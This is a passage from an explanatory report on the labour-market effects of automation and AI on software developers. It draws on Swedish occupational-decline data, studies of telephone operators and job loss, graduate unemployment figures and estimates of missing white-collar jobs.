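Swedish records cover much more of people's careers. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) followed Swedes aged 25 to 36 in 1985 through to 2013. They compared people whose occupation later declined, such as typists and machine fitters, with similar people in other occupations. They counted an occupation as declining if employment in its American equivalent had fallen by more than a quarter. Using American figures made it less likely that events in Sweden had affected both the workers' earnings and the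 measure of decline.

Workers in declining occupations earned 2–5% less over 28 years than they otherwise would have. They were also employed for two to six months less, out of an average of about 23 years. The lower figures come from comparing people in similar occupations and industries. The lowest-paid third of workers in each occupation lost 8–11% of their earnings.

Most people coped by changing occupation, which was common even among workers whose occupations weren't declining. Only 29% of the whole sample still worked in their 1985 occupation in 2013, and a decline in their occupation lowered workers' chance of staying by 4.5 to 11 percentage points. People who stayed in a declining occupation didn't do significantly worse than those who left, perhaps because the departures reduced competition for the remaining jobs.

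The Swedish and American studies seem to disagree about who loses most because they describe different situations. Labour-augmenting technology made occupations grow while changing the skills they needed, so experts in the old methods had the most to lose. When an occupation shrinks, its weaker workers may find it hardest to get a job elsewhere. Developers could face either situation, depending on how much extra software customers want.

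Sweden has strong unions and spends heavily on retraining, which may have kept the losses small. Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though with less precise data. In the comparison of people in similar occupations and industries, no loss of earnings appeared for the first five to ten years. Only four years have passed since ChatGPT came out, so developers' small losses to date are weak evidence of how the rest of their careers will go.

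### When the old job asks for new skills

People who lose a job often earn less for years afterwards. One reason is that employers in their old occupation now want skills they don't have. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change explains 45% of the fall in earnings after a job loss.

Braxton and Taska used online job adverts to measure how much more often employers in each occupation asked for computer and software skills in 2017 than in 2007. They then used a government survey of people who had lost a job through no fault of their own to compare earnings losses across occupations. Earnings fell most for people from occupations where demand for these skills had grown most. They found that this was because of people who switched occupation, typically to work where their existing skills were still useful but the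 pay was lower. For instance, a draughtsman who had never learned computer-aided design might end up selling building materials.

Between 2007 and 2017, developers were better placed than most workers to meet demands for software skills, but now the requirements are changing for them too. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) find in *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, that demand for "AI fluency" has grown elevenfold since 2022. Working developers can learn to use AI agents on the job, but a developer who has been out of work for a year may fall behind.

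A developer who wants to leave software may also find other skilled jobs hard to enter. Ramírez and colleagues expect many of the growing jobs to be in healthcare, construction and management, and estimate that about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. They think only about one in seven workers who have to move could do so with little or no retraining. This forecast covers the whole workforce. Developers are better educated than most workers and may find it easier to move.

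### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

Until about 1920, making a telephone call in America usually meant asking an operator, nearly always a young woman, to plug a wire into a switchboard. Over the next two decades, AT&T converted one city at a time to dial telephones and mechanical switches, which let callers connect local calls themselves. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, didn't get it until 1939.

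*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used these differences in timing to study 2,845 towns and cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had converted by 1940. The number of young operators in a city fell by 50–80% after it converted.

The operators were hard to track because many married and changed their surname. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to find them in the next census, ten years later. They compared each operator with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood, and checked whether the differences were larger in cities that had converted.

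Women who had been operators before the change were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later. Those over 25 were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all, which accounts for more than half of the operating jobs this age group lost. About one in ten of those still working had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the change. The census didn't ask about income until 1940, so this measure uses the typical pay of each occupation and misses pay cuts within an occupation.

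A government survey from the time found that, of 78 women who had lost their jobs as operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later. Another 33 had found work elsewhere, including ten in shops, eight in offices and four in factories. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

The next generation did much better. Young women who reached working age after a city converted were just as likely to have a job as those who reached it earlier. More of them became secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, and more worked in restaurants, which paid less. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

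In software, by contrast, beginners have lost more than experienced workers, probably because software companies still need people who know their systems, while AT&T could close a switchboard overnight. Beginners at least have time to choose a different career. When telephone exchanges stopped needing operators, offices still needed people to type and file. But AI can do part of the work in many office jobs at once, so would-be developers may find fewer openings in the jobs most like software work.

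### What developers and computer science graduates have done since 2022

There is little evidence on where developers go after leaving the occupation. The studies of earlier workers end in 2017 at the latest, and the official job counts don't follow people who leave. The survey of displaced workers that Braxton and Taska used records what people do now, but it covers only about 60,000 households, so it probably includes just a few dozen developers who recently lost a job.

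The best indirect evidence about the first years is reassuring. The Danish records described earlier, which follow workers even if they change jobs, show no fall in average earnings in the two years after ChatGPT's release. In the United States, SIEPR reports that unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If large numbers of developers and other exposed workers were losing their jobs and failing to find new ones, the first figure should be higher, though it wouldn't count developers who had quickly taken worse-paid work. Adverts for software developers also grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to July 2026, which should have helped people trying to return to the field.

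New graduates have had a harder time finding work. According to SIEPR, 5.6% of recent graduates in all subjects were unemployed in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. In 2023, about 6% of recent computer science graduates were unemployed, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. About 17% of those with jobs did work that doesn't usually need a degree, compared with around 40% of recent graduates in all subjects, which suggests that computer science graduates who find work mostly find skilled work. But the 2023 figures predate coding agents, and they don't show how many of the skilled jobs were in software.

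### 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

People who never got hired don't appear in records of job losses. One way to estimate their number is to compare employment with its earlier trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports such an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would be about 33.4 million, or 1.5 million more.

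White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The trend had predicted a white-collar gain of about 800,000 instead. The researchers say the shortfall comes from workers who were never hired rather than from layoffs, which agrees with the payroll data on young workers.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. If growth after 2019 would have been 0.2 percentage points a year slower anyway, for example because more people were retiring, the shortfall would be about 1 million. The 700,000 fall is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a trend.

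AI is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. The decline started in spring 2023, when AI could do little office work on its own. The researchers also mention two other explanations, interest rates and pandemic overhiring. SIEPR adds that remote work may have made beginners less worth hiring, since they learn more slowly away from experienced colleagues.

The evidence that AI has affected beginners is better. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs made up a 3–8% smaller share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 than their average since 2021, according to Irwin and Brown. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. The decline in these industries could still reflect something else they have in common, such as dependence on cheap borrowing.

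### When other professionals build their own software

Some of the missing developers' work may now be going to people in other skilled jobs. This would fit Voss's comparison with typing. The Swedish study used detailed American job categories partly because they separate typists, whose numbers fell sharply, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. With dial telephones, the operators' main task went to unpaid callers rather than to other workers.

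Suppose a hospital employs 40 administrators at $80,000 a year and four developers at $130,000. Once agents let the administrators build their own rotas and reports, the hospital keeps two developers to look after patients' records and hires two more administrators. It still has 44 knowledge workers, but all of them can now build software, up from four. If the two developers who lost their jobs become administrators, they remain in knowledge work but earn $50,000 a year less. But the hospital may well prefer to fill those jobs with people who have worked on a ward.

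The administrators get better tools and no longer have to wait for a developer, but they may not earn more, because a skill that everyone has, like typing, brings no extra pay. An administrator would earn more only if her software were much better than her colleagues' and other employers could see that. The hospital saves $100,000 a year on salaries, which it could keep or spend on patients.

As with earlier programming tools, developers who mainly turned other people's requests into code lose the most. Those who spent much of their time working out what the wards needed can use that skill in other jobs. Kogan and colleagues found that neither labour-saving nor labour-augmenting technology had much effect on earnings in occupations that depend on dealing with people. Their data end before AI could talk usefully with a ward manager, so this protection may not last either.
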